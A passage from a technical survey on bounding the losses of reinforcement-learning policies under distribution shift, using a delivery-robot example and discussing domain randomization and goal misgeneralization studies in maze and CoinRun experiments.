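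Removing probability from good cases has a very different effect from adding it to bad ones. Chen and colleagues relate the TV distance to two models, each allowing only one of these changes. In the first, an adversary deletes a fraction r of the training distribution P and rescales the rest, so the worst mean loss is $\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-r}$. In the second, which statisticians call contamination, a fraction r of deployment cases come from an arbitrary new source and the rest come from P, so the worst mean loss is (1 − r) times the training mean plus r times the highest loss.

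Deletion barely raises the robot's average loss, from 0.0258 to 0.0264 if the owner stops using it for 9% of its deliveries, all on dry floors. Contamination that replaces 9% of the original mix with icy deliveries raises the loss from 0.0258 to 0.0775. This is slightly below 0.078 because the new deliveries replace some of the old icy ones as well as dry ones. If a policy rarely fails, a shift does damage by making bad environments more likely, and it matters little which good environments become less likely.

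Contamination is one reason to put losses on a scale from 0 to 1. If the loss has no upper limit, even a tiny fraction of arbitrary cases can make the worst-case mean loss infinite. Chen and colleagues handle unbounded losses by confining the added cases to a bounded region that contains most of the data and bounding the remainder separately.

### A limit on the density ratio

TV counts a rise in ice from 1% to 10% the same as a rise from 41% to 50%. The density ratio does not. It is 10 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. A limit on this ratio leads to one of the most useful facts about the tail average:

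$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(\pi,P)=\max\Big\{L(\pi,Q):\;Q(\theta)\le \frac{P(\theta)}{a}\ \text{for every }\theta\Big\}.$$

The average loss over the worst fraction a of training equals the highest mean loss in any deployment where no environment is more than 1/a times as common as in training. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) states the result in this form for a finite list of environments.

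The proof has two halves. For the first, take any Q that respects the limit and any threshold t. Then

$$L(\pi,Q)=t+\mathbb{E}_Q[L-t]\le t+\mathbb{E}_Q[(L-t)_+]\le t+\frac1a\,\mathbb{E}_P[(L-t)_+].$$

The first inequality holds because replacing negative values with zero cannot lower an average. The second follows from the limit on the density ratio, because $(L-t)_+$ is never negative. Both hold for every t, including the t that minimizes the right-hand side, and that minimum is the tail average. So no permitted Q can have a higher mean loss than $\mathrm{CVaR}_a(\pi,P)$.

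For the second half, we only need one Q that reaches this value. We take the environments in order from highest loss to lowest and give each one 1/a times its training probability until the probabilities add up to 1. The last environment gets whatever probability remains. The resulting distribution is the worst fraction a of P, scaled up to a total of 1, so its mean loss is the tail average by definition.

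The robot's density ratio on ice is 10, so a = 0.1. The worst 10% of training deliveries are the 1% on ice plus 9% on dry floors, and their average loss is (0.006 + 0.0018) ÷ 0.1 = 0.078. This equals the average loss in the new building. The owner could have computed it before the move using only the training data and the ratio.

The same reasoning covers the tail average in deployment. If Q makes no environment more than k times as common as P does, then the worst fraction a of Q is a distribution in which no environment is more than k/a times as common. It follows that

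$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(\pi,Q)\le \mathrm{CVaR}_{a/k}(\pi,P).$$

When ice goes from 1% to 1.5%, k is 1.5, and the average of the worst 5% in deployment can be no worse than the average of the worst 3.3% in training, which is 0.194. When ice goes from 1% to 10%, k is 10, and the limit is the average of the worst 0.5% in training, all of it icy, which is 0.60. Both limits are exact, although TV × range ÷ a was useless for the second.

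If the density ratio is at most k, an owner who knows only the training mean and the lowest loss can still bound the mean loss after the shift. The excess over the lowest loss is never negative, so its mean can grow at most k-fold. The robot's mean excess in training is 0.0258 − 0.02 = 0.0058, so with k = 10 its mean loss after the shift is at most 0.02 + 10 × 0.0058 = 0.078. An owner who doesn't know the lowest loss has to treat it as zero, which raises the limit to ten times the training mean, or 0.258.

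#### Subpopulations

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, treat the training data as a mixture of unknown subpopulations, such as unrecorded demographic groups. They ask how badly a model can do on any subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction a of the whole. A distribution can be such a subpopulation exactly when its density ratio never exceeds 1/a, so the answer is again the tail average. If the owner assigns the robot to any wing that used to receive a tenth of its deliveries, its average loss there is at most 0.078.

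Duchi and colleagues insist that the tail average be taken over the average losses of environments, not over the losses of single outcomes. Suppose the robot's loss is 1 if it drops a parcel and 0 otherwise, and it drops 2% of parcels on dry floors and 60% on ice. With 1% of deliveries on ice, it drops 2.58% overall. The worst tenth of single deliveries includes every drop, so its average loss is 0.258. This is more than three times the average of 0.078 over the worst tenth of environments, because it allows for a deployment in which drops are more common on every type of floor, which no change in the mixture of floors can cause. The two tail averages are equal only when the environment fully determines the outcome.

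### Bounds from other distances

Researchers often measure a shift with a quantity other than TV or the largest density ratio, sometimes because it is easier to estimate or optimize. Three of these quantities give their own bounds, under different assumptions.

#### Chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative change in probability:

$$\chi^2(Q\|P)=\sum_\theta\frac{(Q(\theta)-P(\theta))^2}{P(\theta)}.$$

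To get a bound from it, write the change in mean loss as an average under P of two factors. One factor is $Q(\theta)/P(\theta)-1$. The other is the loss minus its training mean, a subtraction that changes nothing because the first factor averages to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the sizes of its factors, then gives

$$|L(\pi,Q)-L(\pi,P)|\le\sqrt{\chi^2(Q\|P)}\;\sigma_P(L),$$

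where $\sigma_P(L)$ is the standard deviation of the loss across training environments. For the robot, the divergence is 0.818, its square root is 0.905 and the standard deviation is 0.0577. The product is 0.0522, exact once more, as it always is with two environments.

The bound requires every environment in deployment to have positive probability in training, since otherwise the divergence is infinite. Its advantage is that it uses the standard deviation instead of the range. One extreme environment can determine the range, but a rare environment adds little to the standard deviation. However, the same increase in an environment's probability produces a larger divergence if the environment was rare in training. A rise from 1% to 10% gives a divergence of 0.818, while a rise from 40% to 49% gives only 0.034, although the TV distance is 0.09 for both.

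#### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average under Q of the logarithm of the density ratio. It too is infinite if Q includes anything outside the support of P. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, connects it to TV:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}.$$

With natural logarithms, the robot's KL divergence is 0.144. The inequality then limits the TV distance to 0.269 and the rise in mean loss to 0.156, about three times the actual rise. The square root makes this bound especially loose for tails. Even a KL divergence of 0.01 allows a TV distance of 0.07, and dividing by a = 0.05 gives a limit of 1.4 times the range.

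Most of that slack comes from Pinsker's inequality and not from the KL divergence. The survey by Kuhn and colleagues contains a formula for the highest mean over all Q whose KL divergence from P is at most r:

$$\min_{\lambda>0}\left\{\lambda r+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[e^{L(\pi,\theta)/\lambda}\right]\right\}.$$

For the robot with r = 0.144, this gives 0.078. Computing it requires the distribution of losses in training, whereas Pinsker's inequality requires only their range.

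Gotoh and colleagues show that, for small shifts, the worst mean rises by about $\sqrt{2r}$ standard deviations. This shortcut can mislead because it is an approximation, and the actual value can exceed it. For the robot, it gives an estimate of 0.031, well below the actual 0.0522, because the robot's losses consist of many small values and a few very large ones.

#### Wasserstein distance

None of the measures so far accounts for how similar two environments are. Suppose training used floors with friction coefficients of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, and the floors in the new building have coefficients of 0.29, 0.39 and 0.49. No value occurs in both sets, so the TV distance is 1 and the chi-squared and KL divergences are infinite, even though a robot that can handle 0.30 can probably handle 0.29.

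The Wasserstein distance W(P,Q) measures how far probability has to move to turn P into Q. It is the smallest average distance within pairs that can be achieved by pairing the environments of P with those of Q. If the shares of the three floors are the same in both buildings, the distance is 0.01. Kuhn and colleagues point out that TV is the special case in which every move counts as 1, however short.

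To turn this into a bound, assume that the loss is smooth, in the sense that it never changes by more than K times the distance between two environments. Then the loss within each pair differs by at most K times its distance, and averaging over the pairs gives

$$|L(\pi,Q)-L(\pi,P)|\le K\,W(P,Q).$$

If the robot's loss changes by at most 0.02 for each 0.01 change in friction, K is 2 and the mean loss in the new building is within 0.02 of its training value. This holds even if the two sets of floors do not overlap.

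A lemma in *Beyond Expected Profit* (2026) shows that the tail averages of two random quantities differ by at most the average gap between them, divided by a. The tail average can therefore change by at most K × W ÷ a, which is 0.40 for the robot with a = 0.05. The rise is much smaller if every floor loses 0.01 of friction, because no loss then rises by more than 0.02, and so neither does the tail average. But the average movement is also 0.01 if 5% of floors lose 0.20 of friction each and the rest stay the same. If those are the worst floors, the tail average can rise by the full 0.40.

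The smoothness assumption is the bound's weak point. If the robot begins to skid as friction drops from 0.15 to 0.14, and its loss jumps from 0.02 to 0.60, then K is at least 58 and the bound allows a shift of 0.01 to change the loss by 0.58. The hopper policies that became unstable at torso masses slightly different from their training mass suggest that learned policies can have such jumps. K is the steepest slope anywhere in the range, so one jump makes the bound loose even if few environments are near it.

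All these results apply to a distribution that is sampled once per episode. If the distribution shifted at every step, the bounds would grow with the length of the episode.

### How much better another policy could have done

A bound on how much worse a policy gets does not settle whether its owner should have chosen a different one. The TV bound gives a partial answer. Suppose that $\pi_P$ has the lowest possible mean loss on P and $\pi_Q$ the lowest possible on Q, and let R be the larger of their two ranges of loss. Then

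$$L(\pi_P,Q)\le L(\pi_P,P)+\mathrm{TV}\cdot R\le L(\pi_Q,P)+\mathrm{TV}\cdot R\le L(\pi_Q,Q)+2\,\mathrm{TV}\cdot R.$$

The first and last steps each apply the TV bound to one policy. The middle step holds because no policy performs better than $\pi_P$ on P. A policy that is optimal for the training distribution is therefore within 2 × TV × range of optimal in deployment.

For example, suppose the robot's maker can choose only between the existing policy and a cautious one, which has a loss of 0.05 on dry floors and 0.20 on ice.

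| Policy | Loss on dry floors | Loss on ice | Average, 1% ice | Average, 10% ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.0258 | 0.078 |
| Cautious | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.0515 | 0.065 |

The existing policy has half the average loss of the other policy in training, but in the new building it is worse by 0.013. The general bound allows a shortfall of 2 × 0.09 × 0.58 = 0.104, eight times as much. The bound is loose here because more ice hurts both policies, while the bound treats them separately and allows the shift to hurt one and help the other by the maximum amount.

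Comparing the two losses environment by environment gives a better bound. The existing policy's loss minus the cautious one's is −0.03 on dry floors and 0.40 on ice, a range of 0.43. The shift can therefore move the average difference by at most 0.09 × 0.43 = 0.0387. The existing policy was ahead by 0.0257 in training, so it can fall behind by at most 0.0387 − 0.0257 = 0.013, which equals its actual shortfall. The cautious policy overtakes the existing one at about 7% ice.

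The existing policy has a lower mean loss on P than the cautious one, but its range is 0.58, compared with 0.15. Gotoh and colleagues show this kind of trade-off by plotting decisions by mean loss and sensitivity. They add that the choice of distance matters, because a decision can be robust by one measure of sensitivity and fragile by another.

The guarantee assumes that training found a policy with the lowest mean loss on P. If training stops within δ of the lowest, the shortfall in deployment can be larger by δ. The guarantee also covers only the mean. A policy with the lowest mean loss can have a poor tail average on P itself, and some training methods minimize the tail average instead.

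### Small changes to a bad tail

Every bound in this section limits how much performance changes between training and deployment, but not how bad it was in training. If the TV distance is zero, the tail average in deployment equals the one in training, so we still need to measure the training value to know whether deployment performance is acceptable.

A good average can hide poor performance in some groups even without a shift. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, trained classifiers in the ordinary way on three datasets and measured the error rate overall and in the worst of several predefined groups. For recognizing blond hair in the CelebA photographs of faces, the error rate was 0.05 overall but 0.46 in the worst of 16 groups. For recognizing toxic online comments, the figures were 0.08 and 0.35. On the third dataset, which concerned reoffending, they were almost equal at 0.31.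 The averages would not have revealed which classifier performed evenly across groups, and the one with the lowest average error had the largest gap.

The density-ratio results imply that a group making up a share s of the data has a loss of at most the overall average divided by s. The smallest CelebA group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so an average error of 0.05 gives it a limit of 0.05 ÷ 0.008, which is more than 6. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the model could be wrong on every photograph in that group. Zhai and colleagues use the tail average for this reason. When its tail fraction a is set to the smallest group's share, the tail average is an upper limit on the loss in every group, and therefore in any deployment consisting entirely of one group.

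A small change can even mean that the tail was already bad in training. If ice had already filled the worst 5% of the robot's training deliveries, the worst-5% average would have been 0.60 from the start, and moving the robot to a building with 50% ice would not have changed it.

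## How the probability of hard environments in training shapes the policy

The bounds on a fixed policy take its losses as given, but those losses result from training, where the share p of hard environments determined how heavily mistakes in them counted. Even perfect training can produce a policy with a loss close to 1 in rare environments. Raising p slightly may then barely change the trained policy, or may produce a completely different one.

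### One speed for every floor

Suppose the delivery robot cannot tell dry floors from icy ones and has to drive at a single speed v, between 0 and 1, on every delivery. Its loss is $(1-v)^2$ on dry floors, where slow driving wastes time, and $v^2$ on ice, where fast driving causes falls. The mean loss in training is

$$(1-p)(1-v)^2+p\,v^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives a best speed of v = 1 − p. At that speed, the loss is p² on dry floors and (1 − p)² on ice, and the mean loss is p(1 − p).

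| Share of ice in training | Best speed | Loss on dry floors | Loss on ice | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Training on ten times as much ice lowers the loss on ice only from 0.98 to 0.81. Longer training would not help, because each of these speeds is already the best for its mixture. To halve the loss on ice, the robot's maker would have to train on about 30% ice and accept a much higher loss on dry floors.

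In this example, small changes in p have small effects. One extra percentage point of ice in training lowers the loss on ice by at most 0.02. The cost of training on the wrong mixture is also small, because the mean loss of speed v at a deployment share q is

$$q(1-q)+\big(v-(1-q)\big)^2.$$

The first term is the lowest mean loss possible for a robot that cannot see the floor. With v = 1 − p, the second term is (q − p)². If the robot trains on 1% ice and meets 10% in deployment, its mean loss is 0.0981, and retraining on 10% ice would reduce that by only 0.0081. The general bound on this shortfall, 2 × TV × range, is 0.176.

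### A choice between two policies

Suppose instead that the maker can choose between only two policies. The fast policy has a loss of 0 in easy environments and 1 in hard ones. The steady policy has losses of 0.05 and 0.10. If p is the probability of a hard environment in training, their mean training losses are p and 0.05 + 0.05p, which are equal at p = 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%.

When 5% of training cases are hard, the fast policy has the lower mean loss, at 0.0500 compared with 0.0525 for the steady policy. At 5.5%, the steady policy has the lower mean loss, at 0.0528 compared with 0.0550. Adding half a percentage point of hard cases therefore cuts the trained policy's worst loss from 1 to 0.10, even though the two training distributions are only 0.005 apart in total variation and neither policy's own mean loss changes by more than 0.005. The worst loss changes this much because retraining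 replaces one policy with the other, so bounds for a fixed policy do not cover the change. If a maker reduces the hard cases from 5.5% to 5% to save simulation time, retraining can raise the worst loss from 0.10 to 1.

The switch is barely visible in the training average. The lowest achievable mean loss rises smoothly with p, from 0.0500 to 0.0528, because the two policies have nearly the same mean loss where one replaces the other. The switch is abrupt because the maker has only two policies to choose from, whereas the robot with an adjustable speed has a continuous range of compromises, and the best one shifts gradually as p changes.

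Increasing the share of hard environments in training never raises the mean loss on them, provided that training finds the policy with the lowest overall mean loss and the mixture within each group stays the same. Suppose policy A, the best at a higher hard share, did worse in hard environments than policy B, the best at a lower share. To be best at the higher share, A would have to make up for this in easy environments. Easy environments count for more at the lower share, so A would also beat B there, which contradicts B being the best. The loss in easy environments can rise, however, as it does for the robot with one speed.

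The choice of training distribution can greatly affect a policy's performance in deployment. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, trained policies for a hopping robot and a walking robot in one physics simulator and tested them in another, which stood in for the real world. They varied the masses and damping of the robot's links and the strength of gravity. A search procedure adjusted the mean and variance of each parameter's distribution, while the training algorithm stayed the same. The best distribution found raised the return in the second simulator by an average of 102% for the hopper and 80% for the walker, compared with a default distribution. The smallest improvements over five runs were 28% and 19%. The search used returns from the second simulator, so the results show how much a designer can gain by choosing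 the training distribution with tests in deployment conditions. They don't isolate the effect of the probability of hard environments.

### Stopping short of the best policy

Training rarely finds the exact optimum. Suppose it ends with a policy whose mean regret on P is at most ε. Regret, like loss, is never negative, so the mean regret of any group of environments is at most the overall mean divided by the group's share:

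$$\text{mean regret on hard parameters}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{p}.$$

With ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.10 when 10% of training environments are hard and 0.50 when 2% are. At 1% it reaches 1, the highest possible regret, so the training average no longer constrains regret in hard environments. The same is true whenever p ≤ ε. The average alone cannot give a tighter limit, because all of a policy's regret could come from hard environments.

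If the mixture within each group stays the same and the hard share rises from p to q, the mean regret in deployment is at most εq/p. This is the density-ratio bound with regret in place of loss. A maker who wants to keep mean regret on hard parameters below 0.10 needs ε to be at most a tenth of p, so if p is ten times smaller, the limit on ε is too.

A robot that cannot see the floor has some regret that no training can remove, so ε cannot be arbitrarily small. In the example with one speed, the lowest possible loss on each floor is 0, so regret equals loss and the unavoidable regret is p(1 − p). The ε/p limit is therefore at least 1 − p. At 1% ice, the limit is at least 0.99, and the actual regret on ice is 0.98.

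### A theorem about rare hard mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a mouse that can see the whole maze, so it does not have to compromise. Their Theorem 1 gives exact conditions under which approximate training can still accept a policy that pursues the substitute goal (the corner) instead of the intended one (the cheese).

The theorem depends on two definitions:

- A maze is easy if every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal is also optimal for the intended one. This is true when the cheese is in the corner, since the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese.
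- A maze is hard if some policy that is optimal for the substitute goal falls short of the best return for the intended goal by more than a constant C. Most mazes with cheese elsewhere are hard, because the mouse can go to the corner and stay there until the episode ends.

A maze whose cheese is walled off counts as easy, because all policies perform equally well there. If C is above zero, some mazes may be neither easy nor hard. The theorem assumes that neither training nor deployment contains such mazes. Hard mazes have probability p in training and a larger probability q in deployment, and the rest are easy.

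The theorem states that if p ≤ ε, at least one policy has all three of these properties:

- its mean loss in training is within ε of the lowest possible
- it is optimal for the substitute goal in deployment
- its mean loss in deployment exceeds the lowest possible by more than qC

The proof constructs the policy maze by maze, which is possible because the policy's observations identify the maze. In each hard maze, the policy behaves like one that is optimal for the substitute goal but falls short by more than C. In each easy maze, it behaves like any policy optimal for the substitute goal. Its mean shortfall in training is therefore at most p, which is no more than ε. In deployment, the shortfall is more than C with probability q and zero otherwise, so the mean is more than qC.

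Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the theorem establishes only that this failure is possible. The set of nearly optimal policies also contains perfect ones, and the theorem cannot be used to predict which policy training will find. A nearly optimal policy can still fail in hard mazes when p exceeds ε. If ε = 0.01 and p = 0.02, a policy that fails in half of them still counts as nearly optimal.

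The theorem is consistent with the total variation bound, which applies to regret as well as loss. A policy with mean regret of at most ε in training has mean regret of at most ε + TV in deployment. Suppose the constructed policy has a regret of 1 in every hard maze, p equals ε, and the mixture within each group does not change. Its mean regret is then p in training and q in deployment. The TV distance is q − p, so its mean regret in deployment equals the bound.

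If the hard share goes from 1% to 2%, this policy's mean regret rises by only 0.01. Mean regret rises a lot only when q is large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues focus mainly on p close to 0 and q close to 1, where the TV distance is close to 1. Their theorem therefore describes how training on few hard cases can leave a serious weakness that a large shift exposes.

### Domain randomization in three grid worlds

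The same paper's experiments test whether ordinary training finds such policies. They use the maze with cheese in the corner and two other grid worlds. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse should go to the cheese, and the substitute goal is to go to a dish. The cheese and the dish are in the same place in easy mazes and usually apart in hard ones. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Easy mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Hard mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that keeps collecting keys wastes time.

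In each world, they trained policies with domain randomization, varying the share of hard mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. As baselines, they also trained policies on no hard mazes and on only hard mazes. They tested every policy on 256 mazes from the hard generator.

| Grid world | Hard share at which domain randomization begins to do well on hard mazes |
|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% |
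| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, performance on hard mazes fell. The policies still did well in easy mazes, and in hard mazes they did well at the substitute goal, such as reaching the corner. This is called goal misgeneralization, where a policy keeps its skills in new environments but applies them to the wrong goal.

A lack of hard mazes cannot fully explain the poor generalization. Each training update used 256 newly generated mazes, and a run of 200 million steps had about 6,100 updates. If 1 in 100,000 mazes is hard, a run includes about 16 hard mazes. At 1%, each update included two or three and the run included more than 15,000, but the policies for Cheese in the Corner still generalized badly. At that share, a mouse that always goes to the corner has a mean loss at most 0.01 higher than a perfect mouse, so correcting this behavior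 would barely improve the training objective.

Even the best policies have some loss on the test mazes because walls sometimes cut off the cheese. In Cheese in the Corner, this happens in about 7% of mazes from the hard generator and about 18% from the easy generator, since walls can block a corner more easily than an interior square. The practical benchmark is therefore the loss of policies trained only on hard mazes, rather than zero.

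#### What moves the threshold

If the failures come from approximate training, longer training should reduce ε, and a smaller share of hard mazes should be enough to prevent them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese on a Dish by extending domain randomization from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. At a hard share of 0.1%, the policies gradually stopped misgeneralizing. At lower shares, the extra training helped less and less, and even the longest runs did not match what most of the paper's regret-based methods achieved in 200 million steps.

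The threshold also depends on how the maze is presented to the policy. The policy receives each maze as a stack of grids, and in the main experiment six of these showed the position of the dish and one showed the cheese. When only one grid showed the dish, domain randomization was fairly robust even at small hard shares. Extra copies of the dish grid made it much more likely to fail, although they add no information and change neither the rewards nor the hard share. The 1% threshold is therefore specific to this setup, and 1% or even 10% may not be enough for another task.

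Which hard mazes appear in training matters too. In another version of Cheese in the Corner, the hard generator placed the cheese only within a square region around the corner. Policies trained by domain randomization did badly in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, whatever the region's size.

### Earlier results from CoinRun

Earlier work had suggested that a small share of hard levels might be enough. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a policy on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the policy generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

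Langosco and colleagues then trained several policies, each with a different share of levels that had the coin in a random place. A share of just 2% greatly reduced how often the policy ran past the coin to the end of the level, and higher shares reduced it further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this result as preventing goal misgeneralization, but the original paper claimed only a great improvement. Langosco and colleagues did not test shares between zero and 2%, so their experiment could not show whether smaller shares would fail.

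The loss in CoinRun is also hard to interpret because a character running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained a policy on 100,000 levels with the coin always on the right and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The policy collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline that moved and jumped to the right at random did only 3.63 percentage points worse. Even that small difference may come from the trained policy's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so its success rate above one half isn't evidence that it learned to go for the coin.

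Researchers have also varied the goal's position in every training level rather than only a few. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each CoinRun level, and the resulting policy could collect coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues similarly placed the cheese in a maze at random within a region around the top-right corner. Results improved as the region grew, but the policy kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In these experiments, going straight to the usual spot reduces reward in almost every training level, whereas in the version of Cheese in the Corner with a restricted region, it does so only in the small share of levels from the hard generator.

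### Simple policies and rare corrections

Theorem 1 does not explain why training would produce the policy that goes to the corner rather than an equally acceptable one that finds the cheese. One explanation is that going to the corner is simpler. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a version of Cheese in the Corner without interior walls. This version has only 14,520 possible states, so a policy's regret could be calculated exactly at any point in training.

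In a typical run, the cheese was in a random square in 60% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The policy learned in three stages. It first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. After a long plateau, it switched to heading for the corner by a route that passed through the cheese where possible. Later, it switched to going straight to the cheese. Stopping the run during the second stage would have produced a policy that goes to the corner, even though the cheese was in a random place in most training episodes.

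The researchers measured complexity by the local learning coefficient. A low value means, roughly, that a large region of the network's possible weights gives nearly the same regret. Across 25 runs, their estimates averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, so complexity rose with each switch while regret fell.

Their theory describes an idealized learner that updates probabilities over policies as it sees more episodes. After n episodes, it can prefer the simpler of two policies, despite its higher regret, if

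$$\Delta\lambda>\frac{n}{\log n}\,\Delta G,$$

where Δλ is the difference in complexity and ΔG the difference in mean regret. The hard share enters through ΔG. The policy from the second stage is already perfect when the cheese is in the corner. If its mean regret is h when the cheese is in a random place, then ΔG = ph, and rare hard mazes make the simpler policy's disadvantage small.

With a complexity difference of 200, about the gap between the second and third stages, and h = 0.5, the idealized learner switches to the better policy after about 43,000 episodes if p is 10% and about 530,000 if p is 1%. These figures show that extra training can make up for a low share of hard environments, and that the number of episodes needed rises slightly faster than 1/p. They are not forecasts for neural networks, because the link between the idealized learner and ordinary training is still an analogy.

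The experiments partly fit this picture. Elliott and colleagues varied the share of randomly placed cheese from 40% to 70% and used three discount factors. With a discount factor of 0.98, some runs at 70% skipped the second stage. With 0.99, which favors short routes less, every run at 60% or 70% skipped it. So both the hard share and the reward for speed affect which policies training passes through. Elliott and colleagues did not test hard shares as low as those at which Abdel Sadek and colleagues found failures.

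### When the policy can identify the environment

If the robot has a sensor that shows whether the floor is icy, it no longer has to compromise on speed. It can drive at speed 1 on dry floors and 0 on ice, with a loss of 0 on both. Each floor's loss depends only on what the policy does on that floor, so the same policy has the lowest mean loss for every training probability p between 0 and 1.

Even when a policy can observe which environment it is in, the probability of hard environments still affects the policy that imperfect training produces. A network with a floor sensor may learn to ignore it if ice is rare enough in training, just as the mouse went to the corner even though it could see the cheese elsewhere. The sensor removes the need to compromise between icy and normal floors, but an average shortfall of ε in training still allows a shortfall of up to ε/p in an environment with probability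 p.

#### Memory in place of a sensor

A policy can sometimes do without a sensor if it remembers earlier events in the episode. Suppose the robot can feel ice under its wheels once it has driven the first metre of a 100-metre delivery, and each metre counts equally towards the loss. It should drive the first metre at speed 1 − p and the rest at the ideal speed for the floor. With 1% ice in training, its loss on ice falls from 0.98 to 0.0098.

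*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea into a theory. For each episode, a simulator picks one of M environments with equal probability. One of these environments matches the real world, but the policy is not told which. The theory assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest mean loss among all policies with memory. It describes how much worse that policy performs in the real environment than the best policy for that environment.

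The proof first constructs a policy that is easier to analyse. When the environments are clearly different, this policy tries the actions that best distinguish them, rules out the environments that don't fit the results, and then acts optimally for the one that remains. Suppose its regret is at most C in every environment. The policy from domain randomization has the lowest mean regret, so its mean regret is also at most C. The real environment has weight 1/M in that mean, so the regret there is at most MC. This is the ε/p argument with ε = C and p = 1/M. If the environments were not equally probable, the bound would be C divided by the probability of the real one.

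The value of C depends on how long an episode lasts. Let H be the number of steps, and suppose the policy can get from any state to any other in an average of at most D steps. If any two environments differ clearly in the effect of at least one action, the total reward lost to identifying the environment grows only as a power of log H. As a share of the whole episode, it shrinks almost as fast as 1/H. Without that condition, some environments may be too similar to tell apart, but Chen and colleagues still prove that the regret on a scale from 0 to 1 is at most a constant times

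$$D\sqrt{\frac{M^3\log(MH)}{H}}.$$

They also show that no policy can avoid a regret of order $\sqrt{DM/H}$ in every such set of environments. Memory therefore reduces the compromise as episodes get longer, but doesn't remove it.

The condition on D is essential because an experiment is only useful if the robot can recover from it. If the first metre of ice sends the robot down a staircase, it learns what kind of floor it was on too late to use that information. Chen and colleagues prove that without this condition, the regret can stay at a constant fraction of the maximum no matter how long the episode lasts.

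Any exact value of a continuous parameter such as friction has probability zero, so the theory instead divides C by the probability of environments close to the real one. It also adds a term for how much the policy's performance can vary among those environments. If training seldom includes floors that resemble the real one, the guarantee is weak, even if the real friction lies well inside the training range.

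Rare environments remain a problem when detecting them adds to the policy's loss. Suppose the robot can detect ice only by braking hard at the start of a delivery, which adds 0.02 to its loss on any floor and lets it drive at the ideal speed afterwards. Its mean loss is 0.02 with the test and at least p(1 − p) without it, where p is the fraction of training deliveries on ice. The test therefore lowers the mean loss only if ice makes up more than about 2% of training. At 1%, the best policy skips the test and has a loss of 0.98 on ice, while at 3% it tests every floor and has a loss of 0.02 on ice. If deliveries were ten times as long, the same braking would add only 0.002, and the test would lower the mean loss from about 0.2% ice.

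## When a shift that looks small does large damage

The guarantees for a fixed policy depend on four conditions that are easy to overlook. The loss in any deployment environment must not exceed the maximum loss used in the bound. The distance measure has to suit the way the loss varies. The environment has to be drawn at random once per episode, and each parameter value has to produce the same environment as it did in training. If any of these conditions fails, a shift that looks small can do great damage, even without the jump that retraining can cause.

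### An environment that training left out

Suppose the delivery robot's new building has a corridor that sometimes floods, and the robot's loss in a flood is 1. Floods never occurred in training, so the density-ratio, chi-squared and KL bounds give no limit, and the strict worst case rises from 0.60 to 1 however rare the floods are.

The mean cannot jump like this. If floods replace dry floors on 1% of deliveries, the mean loss rises from 0.0258 to 0.0356. The average loss over the worst 5% of deliveries rises more, from 0.136 to 0.332, because floods make up a fifth of those deliveries.

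The total variation bound still holds, provided that its highest loss covers the flood. The worst mean loss within a TV distance of 0.09 is then 0.09 × 1 + 0.024 = 0.114. An owner who instead used 0.60, the loss on ice and the highest seen in training, would get a limit of 0.078, which the actual mean could exceed by almost half. For an environment that nobody has tested, the only safe value for the highest loss is 1, the top of the scale.

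When p is zero, the ε/p limit on regret no longer applies, so good training results give no reason to expect a low loss in the flood either. The policy may still perform adequately, but only if something it learned in other situations happens to carry over.

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha et al., 2025) presents a method meant to detect such cases before deployment. An environment counts as out-of-distribution if its parameters lie outside the set that training covered. The method trains several critics, networks that estimate future return, to give similar estimates on data from an ordinary simulator and different estimates on data from a simulator with more varied parameters. If their estimates also differ on a small set of recordings from the deployment environment, the method widens the range of simulated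 parameters and trains further.

To justify this, Danesh and colleagues state that the critics' correct values must change by at least a fixed multiple of the distance between the old and new parameters. Their assumptions do not support such a minimum, because they only limit how fast rewards and dynamics can change between nearby states and actions. For example, repainting a robot that has no cameras changes a parameter but does not change the robot's returns. A parameter outside the training range is a reason to test the policy there, but the distance alone is not enough to predict the harm.

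### Small in kilograms, large in probability

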